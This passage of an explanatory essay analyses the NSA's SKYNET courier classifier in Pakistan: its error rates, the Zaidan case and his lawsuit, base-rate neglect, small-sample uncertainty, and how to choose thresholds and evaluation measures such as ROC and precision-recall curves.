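How much a phone's movements reveal about its owner depends on whom we compare the owner with. If the analysts' best figures are right, couriers are thousands of times more likely than random Pakistanis to score above the test threshold. But they may be hardly more likely to do so than reporters who cover al-Qaeda, because such reporters make similar trips and meet some of the same people. So a flag is strong evidence that Zaidan was not a typical phone user, but very weak evidence that he was a courier rather than a journalist. More call records would do little to settle which he was, while a different kind of evidence, such as what he broadcast after each trip, would help much more.

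An overall false alarm rate can hide this problem. Suppose 100 reporters in Pakistan regularly met militants, and each used one phone. A random sample of 100,000 of the 55 million selectors would contain, on average, only 0.2 of their phones, so the analysts probably tested the classifier on none of them. The classifier could flag all 100 and still achieve its best false alarm rate of 0.008%, because these reporters would make up only about 2% of the 4,400 false alarms expected at that rate.

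These errors would affect people whose work requires the behaviour that looks suspicious. Jameel Jaffer of the American Civil Liberties Union told The Intercept that reporters and human rights workers sometimes have to speak with people officials would rather they avoided. Bergen, who interviewed bin Laden in 1997, said the same standard would cast suspicion on any journalist who had spent time with al-Qaeda.

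Aradau and Blanke (2017), in *Governing others*, cite the SKYNET slides in a broader argument about how security agencies decide who is suspicious. They argue that algorithms mark people as anomalies (departures from a pattern in the data) rather than as enemies or dangerously abnormal. On this view, a person can come under suspicion without anyone accusing them of an act or an allegiance.

That describes part of what happened to Zaidan, since frequent travel set the couriers apart from typical Pakistanis. But the random forest flagged phones for resembling the known couriers' phones, not simply for being unusual. Someone told only that a phone is unusual would have reason to ask why, whereas a resemblance to a known courier's phone already suggests an answer.

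Retellings often drop the distinction. The News International's *You're being watched* summarises an account by the historian Yuval Noah Harari in which the NSA used Skynet to place people on a list of suspected terrorists. The newspaper then describes an algorithm that assesses how likely someone is to become a terrorist. The courier experiment did not predict this, and Zaidan was apparently on the watch list before it began.

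### Did flags lead to drone strikes?

According to the headline of Grothoff and Porup's article, SKYNET "may be killing thousands of innocent people". They inferred a link between the classifier and American drone strikes in Pakistan, but conceded that they did not know what happened to people after the classifier flagged them.

Their suspicion had some basis. The Intercept reported, citing other documents from Snowden, that the United States often used metadata and phone tracking to help identify drone targets. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". His remark makes a link possible but doesn't establish that the courier model contributed to any strike. The analysts' slides on the experiment describe a search for similar phones and don't appear to mention strikes.

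One of Robbins's objections was that the results were preliminary, as the analysts wrote on their last slide. That is good evidence of how far the work had got in June 2012, but it doesn't show what the NSA did with the model afterwards.

He also argued that killing couriers would make no sense, because their value lies in leading a pursuer to someone else. The NSA's second presentation on SKYNET supports him to some extent. It describes what analysts should do with a suspicious traveller:

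1. Look for common routes and meeting places in the travel records.
2. Search for phones present at those places when the meetings happen.
3. Check those phones for shared contacts and shared handsets.
4. Repeat the procedure with the phones this turns up, and compare them with known and suspected selectors.

The presentation describes a plan for following people, which fits Robbins's account much better than the idea that a high score led straight to a strike. But it doesn't cover what officials did with a suspect after the analysts had finished, and an agency that follows someone may later decide to kill him. Robbins's claim that nobody would kill someone who was only a lead rests on what a sensible agency would do.

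His remaining objection was that the courier model was one input among many. The NSA did list it alongside tools that looked for repeated visits to places of interest, frequent SIM swapping, shared contacts and people travelling together. But most of these tools drew on the same kind of phone records. A reporter who travels like a courier might set off several of them for the same reason, so agreement between them would be weaker evidence than it seemed.

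Robbins acknowledged that he couldn't prove a negative but still concluded that nobody was being killed because of a flaky algorithm, which the documents don't support. Gerwitz (2016), in *Bureaucratic Agency*, welcomed the Guardian's calmer account and thought most readers of the Ars Technica article would conclude that the United States was using flawed algorithms to direct "killer robots". The documents don't support that conclusion either.

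In March 2017 Zaidan and Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist reporting from Syria, sued President Trump and other officials. Their complaint, *ZAIDAN et al v. TRUMP et al* (2017), alleged that SKYNET had falsely classified Zaidan and that this had led officials to put him on a "Kill List". In 2018 Judge Rosemary Collyer dismissed his claim because he had not plausibly shown an injury that would entitle him to sue. She assumed that he was on a SKYNET list of potential terrorists, but found it speculative that this had put him on a kill list. Zaidan had not alleged that the United States had targeted anyone on the SKYNET list.

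Kareem's case lasted longer because he said he had narrowly escaped five air strikes. Collyer dismissed it too in 2019, after the government invoked the state secrets privilege (Boing Boing, 2019), which lets it withhold sensitive national security information. Neither ruling established whether SKYNET's flags were used in choosing whom to kill.

### When a flag leads only to surveillance

Even if Robbins is right that the NSA used flags only as leads, a false alarm would still affect people other than the one flagged. The NSA's analysts wanted to know who was in the same network cell as a "potential courier" when he reached his destination, and whether anyone was travelling with him. The answers may reveal the people a real courier serves, but if the man is a reporter, they reveal his sources and colleagues, who now have a recorded link to a suspect. A false alarm rate measured on the original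 scan doesn't include anyone who comes under suspicion this way.

A label can also do harm without leading to official action. According to the complaint on Justia, Zaidan fled Pakistan for Al Jazeera's headquarters in Qatar after the press reported that the United States had targeted him, and he could not safely leave Qatar for work. Whether or not he was right about the kill list, he had reason to be afraid once it was public that the NSA considered him a member of al-Qaeda.

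Before the first scan, the people building a search for rare targets should write down who counts as a target and the most serious action anyone may take based on a flag. If another office later wants to use the flags for something more serious, such as arresting people on a list that was meant to supply leads, it needs a stricter definition of the target and a new count of the false alarms.

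## Checking the error rates that a developer reports

The precision figures given so far for the courier search depend on the accuracy of the NSA's best rates, a 50% miss rate and a 0.008% false alarm rate, which are both estimates from one small test. Before relying on such rates, a buyer or a judge should find out how many targets and non-targets the developer tested, how anyone knew which were which, where the examples came from, and whether the classifier had already been trained on them. The NSA's slides include enough detail for an outsider to make most of these checks.

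### Seven known couriers

The test had seven known targets, each a pair of numbers identifying a phone line and its SIM card. The analysts tested the random forest as they had tested the average profile, holding out each pair in turn and training on the other six. This method, called leave-one-out cross-validation, is a sensible way to use scarce data because every courier can serve as a test case for a classifier that has not trained on him.

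The 50% miss rate comes from only seven test cases. Half of seven isn't a whole number, so the analysts presumably read the rate off a curve. If the forest found four of the seven couriers, the exact 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 18% to 90%. With a true sensitivity of 18%, the forest would find four or more of the seven only 2.5% of the time, and with a true sensitivity of 90%, it would find four or fewer 2.5% of the time.

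With 1,000 courier phones and 4,400 false alarms, precision would be 4% if sensitivity were 18%, and 17% if sensitivity were 90%. The earlier figure of 10% is near the middle of this wide range. Even finding all seven known couriers would have left the sensitivity uncertain, since a classifier that misses a third of all couriers would still find all seven about one time in 17. The analysts would have needed about 100 known couriers to measure a sensitivity near 50% to within ten percentage points.

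Even this interval is too generous, because it assumes that the seven were independent draws from all couriers. On their clustering chart, the analysts gave al-Qaeda's phones two labels, one for "remote" and one for "local" communications, so the seven seem to come from two groups. Members of a group may travel the same roads and call the same people. When one of them is held out, his colleagues remain in the training data, so the test measures how well the forest finds another member of a group it was trained on. Training on one group and testing on the other would have been a harder and more informative test.

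The seven pairs of numbers may belong to fewer than seven people, because the NSA was looking for suspects who kept swapping SIM cards and handsets. If one courier used two of the pairs, the random forest could have learned his habits from one and recognised them in the other.

No calculation can correct for the couriers who were missing from the test. The NSA could test only on couriers it had already identified, and those may be the easiest to identify. A courier who leaves his phone at home or makes one trip a year might score no higher than a shopkeeper. The test provides no information about how many such couriers there were.

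A second measure on the same slides also suggests how much the results depend on a few phones. For each held-out courier, the analysts apparently took the reciprocal of his place in the ranking of scores, so first place counts as 1 and tenth place as 1/10. The average of these fractions is the mean reciprocal rank. Adding the phones from intelligence reports cut the false alarm rate more than twentyfold, but the mean reciprocal rank worsened from 1/9.9 to 1/14. Both can happen at once because the average depends mainly on the couriers nearest the top, so one of them losing a few places can outweigh a large improvement further down. With only seven couriers, it is hard to know whether either change would happen again with seven others.

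### Eight false alarms in 100,000

The test had far more non-targets, 100,000 randomly chosen selectors, but the better forest's false-positive rate of 0.008% is based on only eight wrongly flagged phones.

A different random sample could easily have produced five or twelve false alarms instead of eight. The 95% interval for the expected count is about 3.5 to 16, or between 1,900 and 8,700 false alarms among 55 million selectors. The earlier forest's rate of 0.18% is based on about 180 false alarms, so its relative uncertainty is much smaller, with a range of about 85,000 to 115,000 false alarms among the same selectors. For a test of a given size, the fewer mistakes a classifier makes, the greater the relative uncertainty in its error rate.

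With 1,000 courier phones, precision would be about 2% at the less favourable ends of the two intervals (18% sensitivity and 8,700 false alarms) and 32% at the more favourable ends. Both rates are unlikely to be at these extremes at once, but the range shows that the reported rates leave precision very uncertain, even when the number of couriers is fixed.

The interval for the false-alarm rate also assumes a fixed threshold, but the analysts set the threshold at the point where the random forest missed half of the seven couriers. It therefore depended on the one or two couriers whose scores ranked in the middle. If one of those men had travelled a little less that month, the threshold would have been lower and more random phones would have passed it.

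The analysts did well to choose the phones at random. *You Get What You Sample* (2026), a study of web security research, reviewed 107 papers and compared their methods of choosing websites to examine. The common shortcut of taking the most popular sites gave persistently biased estimates when researchers applied the results to less popular ones, while random sampling stayed accurate. But a random sample still has to come from the right population. The analysts could not have used a confidence interval from the average profile's early tests to predict how much worse it would do against phones that had stayed in the region.

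### When a test finds no false alarms

A developer may report that a classifier raised no false alarms, but the true rate is unlikely to be zero. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no false alarms among n non-targets is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. So after a test with no false alarms on n non-targets, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

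If the forest had flagged none of the 100,000 random phones, the rule would give an upper limit of 0.003% on its false alarm rate, or at most 1,650 false alarms in the full search. If there were 1,000 courier phones and the forest flagged half of them, the break-even rate would be one in 110,000, or about 0.0009%. Even a perfect result on 100,000 phones could not have shown that the forest's false alarm rate was that low.

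| False alarm rate the developer wants to show | Non-targets needed, with no false alarms |
|---|---|
| 1 in 12,500, the better forest's reported rate | 37,500 |
| 1 in 110,000, for half the flags to be correct | 330,000 |
| 1 in a million, for roughly nine flags in ten to be correct | 3 million |

The last two rows assume 1,000 courier phones and a 50% miss rate. Demonstrating a false-alarm rate of one in a million requires testing 3 million non-targets if there are no false alarms, and about 4.7 million if there is one. The classifier's true rate also needs to be well below the rate its developer hopes to prove. Even a classifier with a true rate of one in ten million has about a one-in-four chance of raising at least one false alarm in a test on 3 million non-targets.

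For most searches, a developer couldn't collect millions of people whose status is known. But when targets are rare, the developer can get a good upper limit on the false alarm rate without knowing anyone's status. Nearly everyone in the population is a non-target, so the share of the whole population that the classifier flags is only slightly higher than its false alarm rate. The NSA's analysts had already scored all 55 million selectors and could have counted how many passed the test threshold, but the leaked slides don't include that count. A count of about 5,000 would have supported the 0.008% rate, while 50,000 would have shown that the reported rate was too low, unless couriers were far more common than anyone supposed.

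This check works only for false alarms. Sensitivity is the share of targets that the classifier flags, so measuring it requires finding some targets.

### Who decided which phones were innocent?

The analysts assumed, without evidence, that the 100,000 random phones belonged to innocent people, and they stated this assumption on the slide. If there were 1,000 courier phones among the 55 million, the sample would contain about two of them. The forest might flag one, and the analysts would wrongly count it as a false alarm. The real number of false alarms would then be seven instead of eight, and chance alone could easily produce a larger difference.

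The assumption breaks down if couriers are common. With 10,000 courier phones, the sample would contain about 18. A forest that catches half of them would flag nine, more than the eight phones it flagged in total. Most or all of the supposed false alarms could then have been couriers, and the reported rate would make the classifier look worse than it was. With a more plausible number of couriers, the assumption is reasonable for measuring the false alarm rate. It could do slightly more harm in training, where the classifier might learn from two unrecognised couriers labelled as non-targets and only six labelled as couriers.

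The labels on the seven couriers raise the same question. The analysts described them as selectors "that we were provided", without explaining how the users had been identified as couriers. With only seven couriers, a single wrong label would affect a seventh of the evidence on sensitivity, while one among the 100,000 random phones would hardly matter.

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, recommend checking labels by hand wherever possible, for example by investigating the false positives or a random sample of cases. That would have been practical here, with eight phones to investigate. They also warn against dropping cases with uncertain labels from the test. Those cases are often the hard ones, and similar cases will come up when the classifier is in use.

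### How the extra examples were chosen

The better forest's extra training examples came from intelligence reports that mentioned couriers, and the analysts had kept only phones with "interesting" travel patterns. So they had chosen the examples partly for a trait the forest would use to recognise them.

How much this matters depends on which phones the analysts used as targets in the second test, which they didn't record on the slides. If they tested only on the original seven couriers, the improvement is evidence, though from very few cases, that the extra phones helped the forest find couriers whom nobody had selected in this way. If the extra phones also counted as targets, the test counted it as a success when the forest found frequent travellers in a group that the analysts had already limited to frequent travellers. The forest's sensitivity to couriers in general would then be lower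 than reported, or the false alarm rate needed to catch half of them would be higher.

Targets and non-targets that come from different sources can mislead a classifier in a less obvious way. Arp and colleagues showed this with software that detects malicious Android apps. They took 10,000 harmless apps from Google's app store and added 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app stores. A classifier using Drebin, a well-known set of features for this task, had a sensitivity of 96%. When they replaced the malicious apps with 1,000 malicious ones from Google's store, sensitivity fell to 85%. In the mixed data, one of the five strongest signs that an app was harmless was the web address of Google's store, so the classifier had partly learned to tell where an app came from. The problem was hard to see from overall accuracy, which fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%.

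The courier data had a similar weakness. The known couriers' phones came from the agency's files, while the ordinary phones were drawn at random. For example, if the NSA held more complete records for phones it was already watching, the forest could have learned to recognise phones under surveillance rather than couriers. There is no evidence that this happened, but a test that takes its targets from the same files could not detect it.

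### Patrick Ball's criticism

The best-known criticism of the test came from Patrick Ball of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, who said in the 2016 Ars Technica article that the NSA's assessment was worthless if it used the same records to train and test the model. Mic's *The NSA's Skynet Is Sounding More and More Like the Skynet* quotes him explaining that the usual practice is to hold some data out of training, and that without this step the assessment would be "ridiculously optimistic".

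Ball was right that a classifier shouldn't be tested on its training examples. It can memorise them, so the test is like an exam whose questions the students have already seen answered. But his criticism began with "if", and people who repeated it often dropped the condition. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* describes Ball as calling the NSA's methods ridiculously optimistic because of a flaw in how it trains the algorithm. The slides contradict this for the couriers, since the analysts left each courier out of the training data before testing the classifier on him.

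The slides are less clear about the non-targets. The analysts trained the forest to tell couriers from 100,000 random selectors, then reported error rates on "100k test selectors". These could be two separate samples or the same one. Popular Science describes the program as learning from all the normal patterns before it looked for the seventh courier, but that account relies on the same slides.

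If the analysts used the same sample for training and testing, the false alarm rate is too low, perhaps by a lot. Each tree in a random forest usually trains on a random sample that leaves out about 37% of the examples. About 63% of the trees therefore train on any given ordinary phone in the training data, labelled as a non-target, and a fully grown tree will nearly always reproduce that label. So the phone could hardly score above 37%, however much it resembled a courier's, while it could score 100% in a forest that hadn't trained on it. Developers can avoid the problem by scoring each phone only with the trees that didn't train on it, or by drawing a fresh sample. With 55 million selectors available, the NSA could easily have drawn one. Counting the flags in the full search would also have exposed the error.

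Ball's other objections were unconditional. He pointed out that very few known terrorists were available to train and test the model, and he told SC Magazine that the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation inadequate. Jim Treinen, a vice president at the security company ProtectWise, agreed that such a small training set risked overly optimistic results. The wide interval for sensitivity and the apparent grouping of the seven couriers support both men's criticisms. Holding couriers out prevents fitting the model to their records before testing it on them, but it doesn't make seven related phones representative of every courier in Pakistan.

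Test data can also leak into a result when a developer tries several classifiers on one small test and reports the best. Some of that classifier's lead will be luck. The analysts' charts compare four versions of the average profile and two of the random forest on the same seven couriers. Arp and colleagues recommend choosing the settings and the threshold on a separate validation set and leaving the test data unused until the end. The NSA could hardly have done so with only seven couriers to divide up.

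### The same errors in published research

These failings also appear in academic research, not just in a spy agency's rough internal work. Arp and colleagues examined 30 papers that applied machine learning to security, published at the field's four leading conferences over ten years. Two reviewers checked each paper for ten common errors, and every paper had at least three. Sampling bias, where the test data don't represent the real problem, was at least partly present in 90% of the papers. Data snooping, where a classifier benefits from information it wouldn't have in practice, was at least partly present in 73%. The base-rate fallacy was fully present in 10%.

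Base-rate neglect was far from the most common error in the 30 papers that Arp and colleagues reviewed. A reader who corrects for the base rate but accepts the reported error rates may still be badly misled. However, 49 of the researchers whose papers were reviewed answered a survey, and 77% of them agreed that the base-rate fallacy occurs frequently in security papers. Arp and colleagues chose the papers as representative examples, not at random, so the percentages from their review may not hold for the whole field. They also stressed that all of the papers made valuable contributions.

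Newer methods have brought new versions of the same errors. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 on large language models and security. Every paper had at least one of nine kinds of error, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the instances. In 65% of the papers, test data had leaked into training or probably had. More than half of those cases were only probable, because companies rarely disclose their training data, which may well include public test sets. In an experiment on finding software flaws, the reviewers deliberately leaked 20% of the test data into training. This raised the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1, by about 0.08 to 0.11.

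They also showed that a reported rate may apply to only one version of a classifier. They rebuilt a published hate-speech detector, whose developers had identified the underlying model only as "GPT-4", and ran it with three dated versions of OpenAI's model. Its sensitivity was 82% with one, 41% with another and 62% with the third. A developer who updates the underlying model therefore needs to measure the error rates again, even if the product's name stays the same.

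Work from 2026 suggests that these problems persist in intrusion detection, the field Axelsson addressed in his warning about base rates. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) cites a survey of 91 studies on protecting internet-connected devices. The survey attributed near-perfect accuracy to class imbalance and biased evaluation rather than to a real ability to detect attacks. This was a qualitative judgement made without controlled experiments. *Stream Assembly Is an Uncontrolled Treatment in Streaming Intrusion-Detection Benchmarks* (2026) cites evidence that correcting errors in a popular test dataset changes detectors' measured performance.

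An error rate can be misleading even if someone else reproduces it. Many conferences invite reviewers to rerun a paper's code, but *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) points out that this often misses sampling bias and the base-rate fallacy. A second team that runs the same program on the same unrepresentative data will get the same misleading rate. To learn more, the team needs new targets from a different source and a fresh sample of the population that the classifier will search. It should also report counts alongside percentages, so that readers can see when a 57% miss rate comes from only seven targets.

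## Choosing the threshold and the measure of success

When targets are rare, choosing a classifier by accuracy can favor one that finds none of them. If 1,000 of the 55 million phones in the NSA's search belonged to couriers, a rule that flagged nobody would be 99.998% accurate, while the NSA's better random forest would be 99.991% accurate. The rule's only errors would be the 1,000 missed couriers. The forest would miss only 500, but its 4,400 or so false alarms would bring its total errors to about 4,900.

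Accuracy leads to this choice because it counts every error equally. The forest raises 8.8 false alarms for each courier it finds, so anyone who would accept nine false alarms to find a courier should prefer it. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that ranking classifiers by accuracy amounts to assuming that a miss and a false alarm do equal harm. They point out that in criminal sentencing this would equate wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release. They also used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them.

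### Setting the threshold from costs

How likely must it be that someone is a target before a flag is worth raising? Let C be the harm of a wrong flag and B the benefit of a right one, both compared with leaving the person alone. If the person has a probability p of being a target, a flag brings an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × C. The benefit is larger when

p > C ÷ (C + B)

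Pauker and Kassirer introduced this rule to medicine to decide when a doctor should treat a patient without further tests. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) explains that B is the difference treatment makes to someone who has the disease. B already includes the harm of leaving a target alone, so the rule needs no separate term for a miss. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general version for classifiers, which is to choose the label with the lowest expected cost.

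The threshold therefore depends on the action. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that a doctor may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, but wants near certainty before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, describe a model that helps surgeons choose between conservative and advanced surgery for an ovarian tumour. A common threshold for advanced surgery is a 10% chance of cancer, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%.

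For the courier search, suppose that reading the file on a flagged phone costs an analyst one hour, and that finding a courier is worth 1,000 hours. The threshold for reading a file is then 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.1%. Now suppose an official is considering an irreversible act, such as a killing, and judges that doing it to the wrong person would be 99 times as bad as doing it to a courier would be good. The threshold is 99%. (Many people would set it higher or reject the trade altogether.)

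With one courier phone in 55,000, a flag needs a likelihood ratio of about 55 to reach the threshold for reading a file, and about 5.4 million to reach the threshold for killing someone. A flag from the better forest has a ratio of 6,250, which is well above the ratio needed for reading a file but nearly 900 times too small for killing someone.

One threshold can't serve both purposes. If the analysts set it at 0.1% and another office uses the flags to decide whom to kill, some of the people it kills will have had only a one-in-1,000 chance of being couriers. If they set it at 99%, the file readers will never see most of the couriers they could have found. The two offices can share a score, but each needs its own threshold and its own evidence that scores at that level are reliable.

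The rule applies to each person separately, but precision is an average over everyone on the list. A list with 10% precision may include phones near the threshold whose chance of belonging to a courier is well below 10%. An official who needs at least a 10% chance in every case should therefore not act on the whole list.

The rule also needs a probability, which a random forest doesn't directly supply. If 60% of the trees label a phone "courier", the phone doesn't necessarily have a 60% chance of belonging to a courier. To turn these scores into probabilities, a developer has to check how often phones with a given score belong to couriers, and seven known couriers are too few for that.

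Some developers avoid weighing missed targets against false alarms by choosing the threshold that maximises the Youden index, which is sensitivity minus the false alarm rate. Van Calster and colleagues object that this implicitly sets the threshold at the base rate. In the courier search, it would mean flagging every phone with more than a one-in-55,000 chance of being a courier's, which makes sense only if finding one courier is worth about 55,000 false alarms. They also object to fixing sensitivity in advance, as in "we must find 90% of cancers", because the number of false alarms this requires could be small or enormous.

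### The price of one more courier

Lowering the threshold catches more targets, but each additional target tends to bring more false alarms than the last. The NSA's analysts reported only one point on this trade-off for the better forest, a 0.008% false alarm rate at a 50% miss rate. The other points in the table below are estimates that assume couriers' scores and ordinary phones' scores follow bell curves of equal width, spaced to match the reported point.

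| Sensitivity | Couriers found, of 1,000 | False alarms | Precision | Extra false alarms per extra courier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 250 | 240 | 51% | 1 |
| 50% | 500 | 4,400 | 10% | 17 |
| 75% | 750 | 53,000 | 1.4% | 195 |
| 90% | 900 | 348,000 | 0.3% | 2,000 |
| 99% | 990 | 4.1 million | 0.02% | 41,000 |

False positives rise this steeply because the couriers not yet found look like ordinary phone users, and there are 55 million ordinary phones. Raising sensitivity from 90% to 99% finds 90 more couriers and wrongly flags another 3.7 million phones.

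The right threshold again depends on the action. If finding one more courier justifies reading the files of 1,000 people who aren't couriers, the analysts should lower the threshold until they catch about 80% of couriers, with about 88,000 false alarms. At the 99% threshold for an irreversible act, they would catch about 13 of the 1,000 couriers, and only if extreme scores still followed the bell curves, which no test on 100,000 ordinary phones could confirm.

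### ROC curves and precision-recall curves

A developer who doesn't yet know how serious each kind of error is may want to compare classifiers across every threshold. The usual tool is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate. The area under the curve equals the chance that a random target scores higher than a random non-target, so it is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier.

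In the bell-curve example, the area under the ROC curve is 0.996, close to the maximum of 1, even though 90% of the classifier's flags are wrong when it catches half the couriers. Most of the area comes from thresholds that nobody would use. In a search of 55 million phones, a false alarm rate of 0.1% means 55,000 false alarms, and higher rates take up 99.9% of the chart's width.

The alternative is the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against sensitivity (called "recall" in machine learning). Random guessing gives an area under this curve equal to the base rate, so an area of 0.05 may be poor or excellent depending on how rare the targets are.

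Researchers have argued for years about which curve suits rare targets. In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) simulated a classifier that caught 500 of 1,000 targets. It raised 160 false alarms among 1,000 non-targets and 1,600 among 10,000. The ROC curve was the same in both cases, but precision fell from about 75% to about 25%. They also tested programs that search for the genes of microRNAs, a class of short RNA molecules, on 13,555 candidates, of which 111 were real. The program with the largest ROC area, 0.886, had a precision-recall area of 0.054. Another had a smaller ROC area, 0.772, but a precision-recall area of 0.106. A biologist choosing by ROC area would have picked the first program, even though its precision-recall area was about half that of the second.

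In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (2024), Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues replied that the ROC curve doesn't hide precision, because anyone can calculate it from a point on the curve and the base rate. In their simulations, the ROC area stayed constant as the ratio of targets to non-targets went from 1:1 to 1:99, while the precision-recall area changed drastically. They concluded that precision-recall areas from datasets with different base rates can't be fairly compared.

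The NSA's test illustrates this point. It included seven couriers' phones and 100,000 ordinary ones, or about one courier phone in 14,000. If four courier phones and eight ordinary phones passed the threshold, precision in the test was 33%. In the full search, with one courier phone in 55,000, the same threshold would give a precision of about 11%. Someone who read the search's precision off a curve drawn from the test would still be neglecting the base rate, because the curve reflects the test's higher one.

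The ROC area has a similar weakness when the non-targets change. Richardson and colleagues added many copies of the lowest-scoring non-target to a dataset, and the ROC area rose while the precision-recall area stayed the same. They see this increase as correct because the classifier faces an easier problem on average. But adding millions of phones that never leave one village would improve an agency's ROC area without removing any false alarms from its list.

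McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, showed mathematically how the ROC area and the precision-recall area differ. Suppose a non-target ranks just above a target and the developer swaps them. The ROC area improves by the same amount wherever the swap happens, while the precision-recall area improves more if it happens near the top of the ranking. They argue that the choice between the two should therefore depend on which mistakes matter, not on how rare the targets are. They recommend the ROC area for early cancer screening, where a miss is very harmful, and the precision-recall area for choosing molecules to test in an expensive experiment.

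They also warn that choosing classifiers by precision-recall area can be unfair, because it tends to favour improvements within the group that contains a larger share of targets. In a simulation of two groups with base rates of 5% and 1%, repeatedly choosing the version with the better precision-recall area made the classifier worse at ranking people in the 1% group. On four real datasets, the results were mixed where the groups' base rates were similar, and the effect was mild where they differed more.

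McDermott and colleagues also found 424 papers claiming that the precision-recall area is better for rare targets, 167 of them without a supporting citation. The claim remains common. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) calls the precision-recall curve "often more informative in skewed domains", and *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects the ROC area for searches that must limit the share of flags that are wrong. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on software for detecting early oesophageal cancer, says that neither area is always preferable and that neither shows how much work the false positives will cause.

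That last view seems right for anyone deciding whether to run a search, because the agency will use one or two thresholds, while the ROC and precision-recall areas are averages over many. The ROC area is still useful for comparing classifiers tested at different base rates, and the precision-recall area is better at revealing when many of the top-ranked cases are false positives.

As a compromise, Richardson and colleagues propose measuring the area under only the part of the ROC curve where the false alarm rate is low. Their limit of 10% suits antibody research, their field, but in Pakistan it would allow 5.5 million false alarms. Van Calster and colleagues reject partial areas because the proper limit depends on the base rate and on how harmful each kind of error is, and a developer who knows these would do better to use them directly.

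*Resolving power* (2023) notes that estimates of the precision-recall curve are imprecise when samples are small and targets are rare. The NSA's test had so few known couriers that each accounted for 14 percentage points of sensitivity.

### Precision at the top, and expected cost

Many offices can review only a fixed number of cases, so they start with the highest score and work down until they reach that limit. The natural measure for them is precision among the top k cases, where k is the number they can review. *Beyond Churn* (2026), a study of bank customers who may withdraw their money, divides precision in the top 1% by the base rate to get the "lift", or how many times better the list is than a random one.

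Precision is usually higher among the highest-scoring cases than further down the ranking. In the bell-curve example, about half of the 500 highest-scoring phones belong to couriers, compared with a tenth of the 4,900 that pass the test threshold. The number of targets also limits the precision a classifier can reach. If Pakistan had only 100 courier phones, even a perfect classifier would score 20% on its top 500. And the office can't tell from a quota of 500 whether the 500th case is worth investigating.

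Expected cost answers that. A convenient version is net benefit, which counts each correct flag as 1 and subtracts the harm of the false alarms in the same units:

net benefit = correct flags − false alarms × (C ÷ B)

The next table applies this to both random forests. It assumes that there are 1,000 courier phones and that someone acts on every flag at the NSA's test threshold. Flagging nobody scores zero in every row.

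| Harm of a false alarm, if a correct flag is worth 1 | Implied threshold | Earlier forest, 99,000 false alarms | Better forest, 4,400 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 (reading a file) | 0.1% | 401 | 496 |
| 1/9 | 10% | −10,500 | 11 |
| 1 (as accuracy assumes) | 50% | −98,500 | −3,900 |
| 99 (an irreversible act) | 99% | −9.8 million | −435,100 |

The two forests are almost equally useful when the response to an alarm is to read a file, even though one raises more than twenty times as many false alarms. Using either forest is worse than doing nothing when the response is much more harmful than the one in the second row.

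It is difficult to agree on how harmful each kind of error is. *Decision curve analysis revisited* describes the ratio of harm to benefit as typically subjective, varying between clinicians and patients. One way to find it is to ask people at what probability they would act. By the reasoning in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man who would accept a prostate biopsy at a 20% risk of cancer, but not below, considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. When people disagree, an analyst can plot net benefit over the range of thresholds they consider reasonable. Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting this plot, called a decision curve, alongside the ROC area.

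### Mean reciprocal rank

The NSA's analysts used two other measures, and neither is a good substitute for precision. One was the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1/rank across the held-out couriers. It worsened from 1/9.9 to 1/14 when they added the phones from intelligence reports, although the false alarm rate fell from 0.18% to 0.008%.

The analysts didn't publish each courier's place, so the places below are invented. They would reproduce all four of the analysts' figures, assuming that each courier is ranked separately against the 100,000 random phones, so two couriers can hold the same place.

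| Courier | Place with the earlier forest | Place with the better forest |
|---|---|---|
| Best placed | 2nd | 7th |
| Next | 6th | 8th |
| Next | 30th | 8th |
| Next | 181st | 9th |
| Other three | Thousands | Thousands |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 1/9.9 | 1/14 |
| False alarm rate when catching four of seven | 0.18% | 0.008% |

With the earlier forest, the courier in second place accounts for about 70% of the total. His fall to seventh lowers the total by more than three times as much as the fourth courier's climb from 181st to 9th raises it. Yet an analyst who read the top ten names would find four couriers with the better forest and only two with the earlier one.

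Mean reciprocal rank suits a search engine, whose user wants one good result near the top. An agency looking for many couriers cares more about how many it finds in the first few hundred results. The analysts' closing summary also put a mean reciprocal rank of "~1/10" next to the 0.008% false alarm rate, but the two figures came from different forests.

### The phones already under surveillance

For the other measure, the analysts searched all 55 million selectors and counted the high-scoring ones that an agency had already tasked, meaning chosen for surveillance.

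| | Tasked in the top 500 | Tasked in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected by chance | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Earlier forest | 5 | 1 |
| Better forest | 21 | 6 |

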